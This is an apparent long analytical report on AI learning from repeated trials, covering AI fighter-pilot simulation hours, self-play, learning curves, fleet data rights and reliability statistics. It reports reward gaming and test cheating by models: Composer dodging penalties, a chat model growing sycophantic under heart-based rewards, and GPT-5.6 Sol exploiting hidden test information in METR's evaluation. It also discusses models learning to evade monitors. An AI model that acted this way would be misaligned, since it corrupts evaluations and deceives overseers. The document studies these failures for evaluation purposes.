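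### Faults that the cycle misses

Engineers can repair only the faults that somebody has recorded and recognised. A fault that occurs on one flight in 100 has about an 81% chance of not appearing in 21 flights. Even engineers who work quickly overnight can't trace a failure that hasn't happened yet unless they find it some other way.

Other faults are common but hard to detect from user feedback. Meta's chat assistant lets users mark a reply with a heart, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that only about 0.1% of its messages received one. Since a false answer and a correct but dull one will usually both go without a heart, the hearts rarely help to tell them apart.

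Developers can also discard failures by accident, as Cursor did with Composer, a model that uses tool calls to read files or run commands. The company at first left invalid calls out of its training data, so an attempt that ended in one never counted against the model. Training then produced a version that made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

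The engineers also had to fix a fault that looked quite different. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made, so the model could avoid a bad score by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Edits would have become steadily rarer if the engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the scoring. In both cases the model avoided a penalty by producing nothing that the training would score. Counting broken calls as failures prevented one way of doing this but did not address the needless questions.

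Shield AI's limit on closing speed could have a similar gap. It should make gun attacks safer, but an agent rewarded for aggression in training may also take risks in other manoeuvres, which only separate tests would reveal.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real use offers some protection against cheating. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each trick becomes "a bug report". This argument is good when users can see the damage, but weaker when they can't or when they like the result.

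### Tuning to the test

Even a sound test becomes less informative when developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and runs them all on the same 100 cases. By luck alone, the best will typically score about 87%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, it will claim a seven-point gain that doesn't exist. On 100 new cases, the score would probably fall to about 80%.

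Teams can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the cycle and using them rarely. This is harder when versions appear every few hours. Cursor checks each new Composer version against its own benchmark before release, so it may run the same tests several times a day. Using them only to reject versions that have become worse reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The distortion can be much greater when the measure is the training objective itself, because training then selects for any behaviour that raises the score. GitHub originally tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximise its acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise for other measures as well, including how much of the suggested code users kept, which it reports rose by 20%. Cursor's actual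 scoring for Tab also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

Training a model harder to win users' approval can make it less helpful. In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart, and used its predictions as part of the score for training a chat model. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when the predictions had a small weight in the score, and by 28% when the weight was tripled. The higher weight also reduced the model's helpfulness score more and made its tone more bubbly. Too much optimisation could produce repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often add a heart when a conversation ends warmly. The hearts came from real users, so a team that tracked only the heart rate would have recorded a success.

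A system can sometimes get a high score by cheating on the test. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

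| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The same runs therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how they are scored. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also reviewed METR's text before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

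METR doesn't claim that OpenAI had tuned the model to tests like these, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Still, a developer who didn't notice the cheating during a test cycle, and chose whichever version scored highest, would be selecting for versions that cheat well.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because further training could have made them better at evading the monitors. METR believes that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

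## What simulated flight hours are worth

A model can become very good at flying a simulator without becoming equally good at flying an aircraft, just as it can become good at a test that its developers use too often. Yet most of the experience that companies claim for their AI pilots comes from simulators, and they usually state it in hours or years of flying, as a pilot would.

Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German company Helsing, shows how hard these figures are to interpret. In May and June 2025 it flew a Gripen E, the newest fighter from Sweden's Saab, over the Baltic Sea. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur controlled the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, while a human flew a second Gripen as the opponent. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The two aircraft fought beyond visual range, where pilots can't see each other and rely on radar and missiles.

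### Fifty years in a few hours

Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, told reporters that before the tests the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot years in only a few hours. He called this "very, very important and remarkable" (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*).

Fifty years of continuous flight, at 8,760 hours a year, come to 438,000 hours. A fighter pilot in a well-funded air force may fly about 200 hours a year, or 10,000 hours over 50 years. Bordes's phrase could mean either total, and the first is about 44 times the second.

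GovConExec, citing Helsing's website, put Centaur's total at more than 500,000 hours. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads Helsing's work on aircraft, told the Financial Times that Centaur gained the equivalent of a million flight hours in 72 hours, ZME Science reported. AIAA's *Saab to Install AI on Gripen E Aircraft* (2025) reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, had already cited 1.2 million hours in March, before the first flight.

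| Published figure | Years for a pilot who never lands | Years at 200 flight hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 hours | 57 | 2,500 |
| 1 million hours | 114 | 5,000 |
| 1.2 million hours | 137 | 6,000 |

The figures fit together best if Helsing counts years of non-stop flight. On that reading, Bordes's 50 years are close to the total on the website, and Lingemann's rate gives about 38 years per day, which agrees with Helsing's claim that Centaur acquires "decades" of experience in as little as 24 hours. ZME Science worked out that Lingemann's million hours would fill more than a hundred careers, but anyone who hears "50 pilot years" will probably imagine one very long career.

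The speakers may also have been counting different things. Nilsson's (2025) slides, *AI on wings*, describe a weekly cycle in which Helsing trained one new agent for three to four days, giving it about 30 years of virtual flying across many simultaneous simulations. Saab then tried the agent in a Gripen simulator and reported its findings to Helsing. The 1.2 million hours in March may cover every agent up to then, while Bordes was talking only about the one that flew. It's also unclear whether an hour in which Centaur fights a copy of itself counts as one flight hour or two.

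Saab now trains its own agents. In Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Nilsson said that an hour of simulated exercise on a new Swedish supercomputer could generate data equal to a billion pilot hours, about 72,000 times Lingemann's earlier rate. Nilsson added that the harder question was how to turn successful flights into a dependable capability.

Simulated hours measure the scale of training. If two agents train in the same simulator and the developer counts their hours the same way, the one with ten times the hours has had far more opportunity to learn. The hours don't measure how good either agent is, and nobody can convert them into a pilot's hours at a fixed rate.

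Any exchange rate between simulated and human flight hours calculated from Centaur's results would apply only to this kind of fight. Nilsson's slides give the score in May as "50/50". Suppose the human opponents had 3,000 flight hours each (an invented figure). If Centaur needed 438,000 simulated hours to match them, it needed about 146 for each of theirs. But the pilots had also used their hours to learn to land, refuel, fly in bad weather and do the rest of the job. They had spent many of those hours getting to and from the training area, while a simulator can start every run at the moment the fight begins.

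Even the 50/50 result is uncertain. Nilsson didn't say how many fights it covered, and a score from May could come mostly from simulators, since Centaur first faced a real Gripen in the air on 3 June. If 50/50 meant five wins in ten, the 95% confidence interval for Centaur's win rate would run from about 19% to 81%. On the same slide, from October 2025, Nilsson asked how Centaur would do after "150 years of more training", which would take five weeks at 30 years a week, and gave only question marks as an answer.

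### Learning by fighting a copy

Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, which scores a model on the results of its own actions. In self-play, its opponent is a copy of itself. Developers differ in the details, but one round goes roughly like this:

1. Two copies of the model start some distance apart in a simulator. Several times a second, each receives the positions and speeds it can detect and gives every possible action, such as a turn or a missile shot, a probability. The program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes tries something unusual.
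2. When the fight ends, the winner scores +1 and the loser −1. Developers often add smaller penalties, for instance for leaving the combat area.
3. The program adjusts the parameters slightly. In the simplest method, the size of the change is proportional to *the actual score minus the expected score*. If the result is positive, every action the copy took in that fight becomes a little more likely, and if it is negative, every action becomes a little less likely.
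4. The new model fights copies of itself again. Developers usually keep some older copies as opponents too, so that the model doesn't forget how to beat tactics it no longer uses.

In the third step, a win also makes the winner's mistakes more likely to be repeated. The method still works because good actions occur more often in wins than in losses, so over very many fights good actions become more likely and mistakes less likely.

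Self-play needs no recordings of human pilots, and the opponent is always about as good as the learner. It can also produce tactics familiar to human pilots. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, flew with Centaur and saw it fake a missile shot before re-engaging, as a human might.

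### Why the machine needs so many fights

In a five-minute fight with ten decisions a second, a copy makes 3,000 decisions and receives one score. It cannot determine from that fight alone which decisions mattered, whereas a human student can have an instructor who says "you turned too early".

The student also knows a great deal before the first flight. He has watched objects move for twenty years and can read a manual on tactics. A model usually starts with random parameters and has to learn even to avoid the ground by trial and error. Most of the F-14 pilots' carrier landings in Hammon and Horowitz's study were already satisfactory at 500 hours, which would be very little training for a model like Centaur. The huge totals of simulated hours therefore partly reflect how slowly such models learn from each hour.

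Many of those hours are also nearly alike. Suppose a developer runs a million fights, 1,000 from each of 1,000 starting positions. If the starting position largely decides who wins, the repeats add little to an estimate of how often the agent wins overall. Statisticians count *m* similar trials as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, each group of 1,000 fights is worth about two independent fights, and the million are worth about 2,000.

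Training has a similar problem. Once an agent wins from a given position 99 times in 100, its predicted score is almost always close to the actual score, so its parameters barely change. More fights from that position use computing time and add flight hours but improve the agent very little.

Centaur trained for a fairly narrow task. In Saab's main scenario, two aircraft fight each other inside a fixed area, each helped by an airborne early-warning aircraft outside it. Thirty more years of this training would probably make Centaur better at such duels, but would give it no practice at fighting alongside three other jets.

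### AlphaDogfight

The best-known victory of an AI pilot took place entirely in a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 instructor 5–0. DARPA later flew AI agents on the X-62A aircraft.

The conditions favoured the AI agent. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and speed, which no real sensor can do. The pilot had to find the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset, and he couldn't feel his own aircraft turn or slow down. The fights also allowed only guns, so neither side had to deal with missiles or an enemy it couldn't see.

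The agent was especially good at firing in head-on passes. US training rules forbid pilots from practising such attacks on each other because they could collide. In the simulation, a collision had no consequence for the agent beyond any penalty its developers had included in the score. The result was strong evidence that reinforcement learning could master a close-range gun duel with perfect information, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform in real air combat.

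Helsing's latest public result has similar limits. At a demonstration for a German minister in September 2026, its Centaur agent won several simulated fights against two former military pilots, one of them a long-serving test pilot. Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* gives no total number of fights. Centaur had presumably trained in this simulator or a similar one for far longer than either man had used it. The demonstration was for Helsing's own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, which is due to make its first flight in early 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*).

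### How a simulator's errors become habits

A simulator is always wrong about something. Suppose its radar loses track of aircraft flying at right angles to the beam, as real radars can, but does so over too wide a range of angles. During training, some copies of the agent will turn sideways to the radar by chance and survive, so that turn becomes more likely. After enough fights, the agent will make it whenever it's in trouble. In a real fight, the enemy's radar will keep tracking the aircraft through the turn, and a missile may follow.

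An agent trained for a million hours in a simulator with faulty radar may rely on the error more heavily than one trained for a thousand, because the simulator rewards the same mistake every time. Random errors, by contrast, tend to cancel out over many trials. Self-play can't correct the error, because the opponent uses the same faulty radar and never punishes the mistake.

Real flights can expose such habits. Saab and Helsing reported three flights, although Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* places the first two in a simulator. The testers varied the distance, speed and angle at which the fights began, and sometimes cut off data from outside the aircraft. Wandt said that Centaur behaved predictably and used the jet's full performance without exceeding its limits. This is good evidence that Centaur's handling of the aircraft carried over from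 simulation, at least for one pilot's flight.

The flights were a much poorer test of whether Centaur's tactics would work. The missiles were still simulated (TWZ, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). If the missile models used in training and in flight both exaggerated the missile's range, Centaur would have fired too early both times and nobody would have noticed. The human opponent also flew an older version of the same fighter, whose performance Saab knew very well. An enemy's aircraft and missiles would be harder to simulate because their makers keep the details secret.

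Saab has since flown its own agent on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent, trained in simulation, controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, but gives no scores.

### Varying the simulator and correcting it

Since developers can't make a simulator perfect, many of them randomly change its friction, weights, delays and sensor errors on every run. A habit that depends on one particular error then stops working, so the agent has to find behaviour that works across the whole range of conditions, which developers hope includes those of the real world.

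OpenAI measured the effect in 2018 with a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. The researchers ended a trial after 50 successes in a row. On the real hand, the median was 13 successes for a model trained with these random variations and zero for a model trained without them.

The variations also made training much longer. The model needed about 100 years of simulated experience with them, and about 3 without, to reach the same performance in simulation. Yet the two versions behaved very differently on the real hand. The longer training helped because the simulated conditions varied, which a total in years doesn't show. Even the better model did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where it typically reached the limit of 50.

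Developers can also use data from real flights to correct the simulator. A University of Zurich team that built a racing drone compared short recordings of real flight with its simulator's predictions. The researchers updated the simulator to include the differences in how the drone moved and how well it judged its own position, then trained the model further. In 2023 they reported that the drone had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

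The team counted real races, which are far better evidence than a number of simulated hours. But the results don't show how many of the wins were due to the correction, since the drone also had good training and good hardware. Eight of its ten losses came from hitting a gate or its opponent. It had also trained for that one track, and its makers warned that a change in lighting could interfere with its camera.

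Table tennis has given a similar result. Science Japan's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) reports that a robot won several matches against people who had played in national tournaments, but lost to current professionals. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* presents the work as taking reinforcement learning from virtual to physical sport. In both sports, real trials are easy to repeat, and a bad one means a broken propeller or a lost point. An air force can't find its simulator's errors this way, because it can't fire thousands of real missiles at real aircraft.

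Helsing now seems to rely mainly on the variety of its simulations. Its chief technology officer, Robert Fink, said in September 2026 that they no longer depended on real recordings of terrain, weather or enemy aircraft. Users choose the conditions and an AI system generates them. This should give Centaur a wider range of practice, but only in conditions that users think to request, and Helsing can't learn from a generated environment how a real enemy's radar differs from the simulated one.

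### Perfect simulators and unusual opponents

Go programs show what can go wrong in self-play even when the simulator has no errors. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so a game in training is the same as a game in a tournament. The best programs learned from tens of millions of games against themselves and became much stronger than any human player.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo was calculating far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Ordinary amateurs could still beat the attacker. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and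 beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The trick probably almost never came up in KataGo's training. It is a poor way to play against a competent opponent, so a copy of KataGo had little reason to try it, and KataGo had little chance to learn how to counter it. More self-play of the same kind would mostly have added games between two players with the same blind spot. An enemy pilot who studied an AI agent for long enough might look for weaknesses in the same way.

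Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then retrained the program to resist it, and they also built a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers won roughly 80% to 90% of their games, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

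## What each further repetition adds and costs

Playing a few million more games against itself would have done little to fix KataGo's weakness. The value of another repetition depends on what was learned from the earlier ones and on the resources the new one takes. Aircraft manufacturers have studied a similar question since the 1930s, counting aircraft built rather than hours flown.

### Wright's curve

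In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at an American aircraft company, published evidence that airframes became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the relationship in the form that economists now use:

*L* = *A* × *E*^(−*b*)

In the formula *L* = *A* × *E*^(−*b*), *L* is the labour needed for one aircraft, *A* is the labour for the first, *E* is the number built so far, and *b* sets how fast the labour falls. Each doubling of *E* multiplies *L* by 2^(−*b*). Engineers came to accept a 20% fall per doubling as typical, which makes *b* about 0.32. A tenfold increase in *E* is about 3.3 doublings, so it reduces the labour per aircraft to about 48% of its previous level. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the tenth takes about 48,000 and the hundredth about 23,000. The first nine repetitions reduce the labour per aircraft by about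 52,000 hours, and the next 90 reduce it by only about 25,000 more.

Practice may not be the only reason unit costs fall as production accumulates. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Methods and tools also improve over time, whatever a particular factory does. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate the two effects using production in the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time. Similarly, if an AI pilot flies better after a year of tests, part of the gain may come from faster computers and better training methods that its developer would have had without the tests.

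The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted to explain learning curves, and dismissed the projection of trends as "a confession of ignorance". According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, his 1962 account held that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If that also holds for a test programme, a tenth flight of the same profile is poor value, and the money would be better spent on flights in new weather, in new formations or against a new opponent.

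### Factories forget

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the labour hours for each one. Aircraft 112 took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, peaking at aircraft 181 in March 1980. Wright's curve can't explain this rise, because it predicts that hours per aircraft fall as the total number built increases.

Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed lost experience. Its output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and experienced workers left when output was low. Under union seniority rules, filling one vacancy could also move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. In his model, each month's experience is 96% of the previous month's plus the aircraft just built, so only 61% of any month's experience remains after a year. Adding this one parameter to the simple curve removed more than three-quarters of its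 unexplained error. The 1977 strike, another possible cause, explained very little.

The model also implies that a factory building *q* aircraft a month never accumulates experience worth more than 25*q* aircraft, because at that point it loses as much experience each month as it gains. At two aircraft a month, its experience levels off at the equivalent of 50 aircraft, even if it has built 500.

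Experience also transferred only partly between products. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, about 70% of what its workers had learned carried over, and Benkard regards this as an upper limit on what would carry over to a completely different aircraft.

A stored version of an AI pilot doesn't fade like this, but the team that maintains it can still forget. If the engineers who know why a particular limit is in the training leave during a long break between contracts, their successors may remove the limit and have to rediscover why it was there.

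Such teams' costs can also fall with repetition, along a curve like Wright's. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting the company's software to a new aircraft takes only weeks, and that the company gets faster each time. The engineers' learning makes each new installation cheaper, but it isn't evidence that the software flies better.

### How errors fall with more data

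For learned models, the equivalent of Wright's curve has error in place of labour. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that a model's error on new examples falls as a power of *m*, the number of training examples:

*error* = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)

Many theoretical studies had predicted an exponent *b* of 0.5 or 1, but the experiments showed that researchers have to measure it for each kind of task. The value of *b* greatly affects the cost.

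| Exponent *b* | Fall in error per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times as much | about 2,200 times as much |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

An exponent of 0.3 gives almost the same curve as Wright's. Suppose a model with that exponent has an error rate of 10% after 1,000 hours of data. Another 1,000 hours lowers it to about 8.1%. After 10,000 hours the rate is 5%, and another 1,000 hours lowers it by only 0.14 percentage points, about a thirteenth of the earlier improvement.

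In the 2017 experiments, better model designs also lowered the error, shifting the whole curve down without making it steeper. With an exponent of 0.3, a design that halves the error lowers it as much as ten times the data would. Models trained on very little data did hardly better than guessing, so a disappointing first batch doesn't prove that the next will be wasted.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) offers a simple explanation for the shape. In its model, a system handles a case correctly only if it has met that case before, and the frequency of the *k*th most common case falls as *k*^−(1+*α*). After *n* examples, the system has probably met the cases that occur more often than once in *n*, so its error is roughly the combined frequency of the rarer ones. That total falls as *n*^(−*α*/(1+*α*)), which gives an exponent of 0.3 when *α* is about 0.43. The author admits that the model is totally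 unrealistic for deep learning but believes that it captures a true cause of the curves. If so, later data is worth less mainly because most of it repeats cases that the system already handles, which is close to Arrow's point about people.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training a self-driving model to imitate human drivers on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, a range of nine doublings. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a later paper that reviews this work, describes the gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount to the score. The last 4,096 hours therefore improved the score about as much as the 16 hours that took the total from 16 to 32.

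A developer can do better by choosing which data to add. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random. *DriveVLA-W0* describes a large robotics study in which the gains came from more varied surroundings and objects.

### Evidence from companies that collect data

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined how Amazon's sales forecasts changed as the company gained data, either by selling more products (*N*) or by selling each product for longer (*T*). Theory suggested that forecast errors would shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*. In practice, forecasts improved as products built up longer histories, but adding more products made almost no difference, so the total volume of data was a poor guide to its value.

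Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to test how the amount of data on past searches affects the quality of results. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of this data, from 0.1% of what it had up to all of it. Assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For rare queries, which made up 74% of all searches, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

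Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found smaller benefits at Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on the top result. People who search for a news event on the first day may behave differently from those who search a month later, so the researchers counted only changes caused by Bing putting a different page at the top. The click rate rose with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches. Google's data would give Bing about nine times as much data as it has now, based on the two companies' shares of US desktop searches, and the researchers estimate that this would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work.

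The two results are compatible. Cliqz saw a typical rare query about once a week, while Bing was already a large search engine. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 search to 10 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a company with very little data gains far more from each extra search. CCA developers are more like Cliqz, because they have few real flights and the events that matter most to them are rare.

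### One lesson for the whole fleet

An air force has to teach each pilot separately, but it can copy corrected software to every compatible aircraft for almost nothing. Suppose that finding and fixing a software fault costs $5 million, and teaching one pilot the same lesson costs $10,000 (both prices are invented). Correcting 500 aircraft and teaching 500 pilots would then cost the same, but doubling both numbers would add $5 million for the pilots and almost nothing for the aircraft. The air force also has to pay for more training when pilots leave or their skills fade. Pilots do share lessons through debriefs and manuals, which cost little to distribute, but each pilot still has to study and practise the lessons.

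Data has the same property. Klein and colleagues call it nonrival because one company can use a record without leaving less of it for others. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 100 hours a year, could give its engineers 50,000 hours of records annually, many more than any pilot could learn from. Most of those hours would be routine, though, and each additional one would add less, as in the curves above.

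Copying works best between identical aircraft. Shield AI's software has also flown General Atomics' MQ-20 drone, several Kratos aircraft and a variant of the Lakota helicopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This shows that the software can operate very different aircraft, but not how much of its skill at a task such as air combat carries over from one to another. Benkard estimated that 70% of production experience carried over between two versions of one airliner built in the same plants, which is a reason not to assume that all of the software's skill does.

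An update can spread an undetected fault to the whole fleet at once, just as easily as a correction, whereas five hundred pilots are unlikely to pick up the same bad habit on the same day. The developer therefore has to pay to test each new version before release, which offsets some of the saving.

### The price of a rare fault

Even a first round of flight tests can take more time than a program has. Bradley said there wasn't enough time for each software company to flight-test on both Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs. The Air Force therefore paired Shield AI with Anduril's jet for real flights, and Shield AI flies General Atomics' jet in simulation.

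A fault that occurs on one flight in 100 takes 100 flights, on average, to appear for the first time. If a test flight costs *c* and a fault occurs on a fraction *p* of flights, the expected cost of seeing it once is *c*/*p*. Fixing it prevents an average of *p* failures per future flight. A fault ten times rarer costs ten times as much to find, and fixing it prevents only a tenth as many failures, so the return on the search is a hundred times lower. Testers usually see the common faults first, which makes each further improvement more expensive even if every repair works.

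The ease of copying offsets some of this. If the fleet will make *N* more flights and each failure costs *H*, the search pays for itself when *pNH* is greater than *c*/*p*, which means *p* is greater than √(*c*/(*NH*)). If a test flight costs $50,000 and a failure destroys a $30 million aircraft, the air force should be willing to look for faults as rare as one in about 2,450 flights when it has 10,000 flights to come. With a million to come, the figure is one in about 24,500, so 100 times as many flights can justify a search for faults ten times rarer.

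This simple model overstates the cost, because one set of flights can reveal many different faults and simulation can find some of them far more cheaply. But time may be a tighter limit than money. The X-62A made its 21 dogfighting flights in about ten months, and at that rate one aircraft would need almost a century to make 2,450. The rarest faults, especially those a simulator doesn't reproduce, will probably be seen for the first time in service.

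### Who keeps the flight data

Records from service will then be among the programme's most valuable products, and several organisations will have a claim to them. The US Air Force is buying the airframes and mission autonomy for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) separately. It owns the standard interface between them, but that doesn't settle the rights to flight records, so the contracts have to specify who may keep the records and who may train on them.

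After a jet approaches another aircraft dangerously, engineers may need information held in separate places to find the cause. The airframe's flight autonomy can log how the jet responded to each command, and the mission autonomy can log what its model received and the commands it issued. The Air Force knows the purpose of the mission and what the human pilots thought of the result.

The question is more awkward because Anduril builds the FQ-44 and also makes mission software that competes with Shield AI's. A YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to the other's in flight, and Anduril said its own software carried out the same test points. A record of both programs flying the same points in the same jet on the same day would help either company. If Anduril, as the aircraft's maker, could keep the whole record, it could learn from its competitor's flying, but if each company kept only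 its own part, neither could learn from the comparison.

Ownership of the records also matters when the Air Force changes suppliers. If a departing company takes its records with it, the fleet keeps the same aircraft but loses some of the experience, much as Lockheed's factory did after a round of layoffs. General Dale White, who oversees the service's most important programmes, has said that companies eliminated from the competition can keep developing at their own expense and return later. They would have a much better chance of catching up if they could learn from other companies' flights.

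The Air Force could avoid both problems by keeping the records itself and giving every approved company access, which would cost little because many companies can use the same data without depleting it. The main objection is that a company has less reason to spend money looking for faults if its competitors will receive the results. Klein and colleagues reject a similar worry about search engines, arguing that sharing takes away only the leading company's exclusive access and gives every company more reason to innovate. But in simulations by Allcott and colleagues, forcing Google to share its data left its market share unchanged after rounding, because Bing's results improved only slightly and most users never noticed. An air force is more attentive than a typical search user and can run its own tests before choosing a supplier, so a small gain in quality could decide a contract.

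Any company can use a competitor's measurements of how the jet turns or when its sensors lose a target to correct its own simulator. A competitor's record of tactical decisions is less useful, because a different program would have turned somewhere else and met a different situation. If the Air Force has to bargain for data rights item by item, the measurements are probably worth securing first.

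## What a good operating record proves

The flight records that companies and air forces bargain over help improve the software, and commanders also need them to decide whether a version is reliable enough to fly. A record with no failures is the easiest to interpret, but even that supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to *e*^(−*pn*). A tester who wants a confidence level *c* needs a record so long that a system with failure rate *p* or worse would have at most a 1 − *c* chance of producing it. Setting *e*^(−*pn*) equal to 1 − *c* and solving for *n* gives

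*n* = −ln(1 − *c*) / *p*

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This is roughly −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, divided by the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Hours or miles can be counted instead of trials.

| Claim, at the 95% level | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| A jet makes a dangerous approach less than once in 50 attempts | 149 attempts |
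| A jet makes a dangerous approach less than once in 200 attempts | 598 attempts |
| Accidents destroy less than one aircraft per 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours |
| Self-driving cars have fewer deaths per mile than American drivers | 275 million miles |
| A flight-control system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 500 CCA, each flying 100 hours a year, would need six years without a loss to support the third claim. Even if the fleet's true loss rate were one in 200,000 hours, half the maximum allowed, it would have only a 22% chance of flying those 300,000 hours without a loss.

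*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, bases its figure of 275 million miles for cars on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are far more common (77 and 190 reported per 100 million miles), so a few million miles without one would be enough to support a claim about either rate. The car industry sometimes accepts a 50% confidence level for components, and at that level the required distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

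All these figures assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would need even longer because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence.

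Military test programmes have far shorter records. If no safety pilot had taken over on any of the 21 flights in the X-62A's dogfighting tests, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate would still be 13% of flights. The bound may be higher, because the officials' statement that nobody had to take over refers to the dogfights and doesn't clearly cover the flights that led up to them. If only five flights included dogfights (an invented number), the bound would be 45%. Engineers also kept changing the software, so neither figure would describe any one version.

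### Why testing can't show very high reliability

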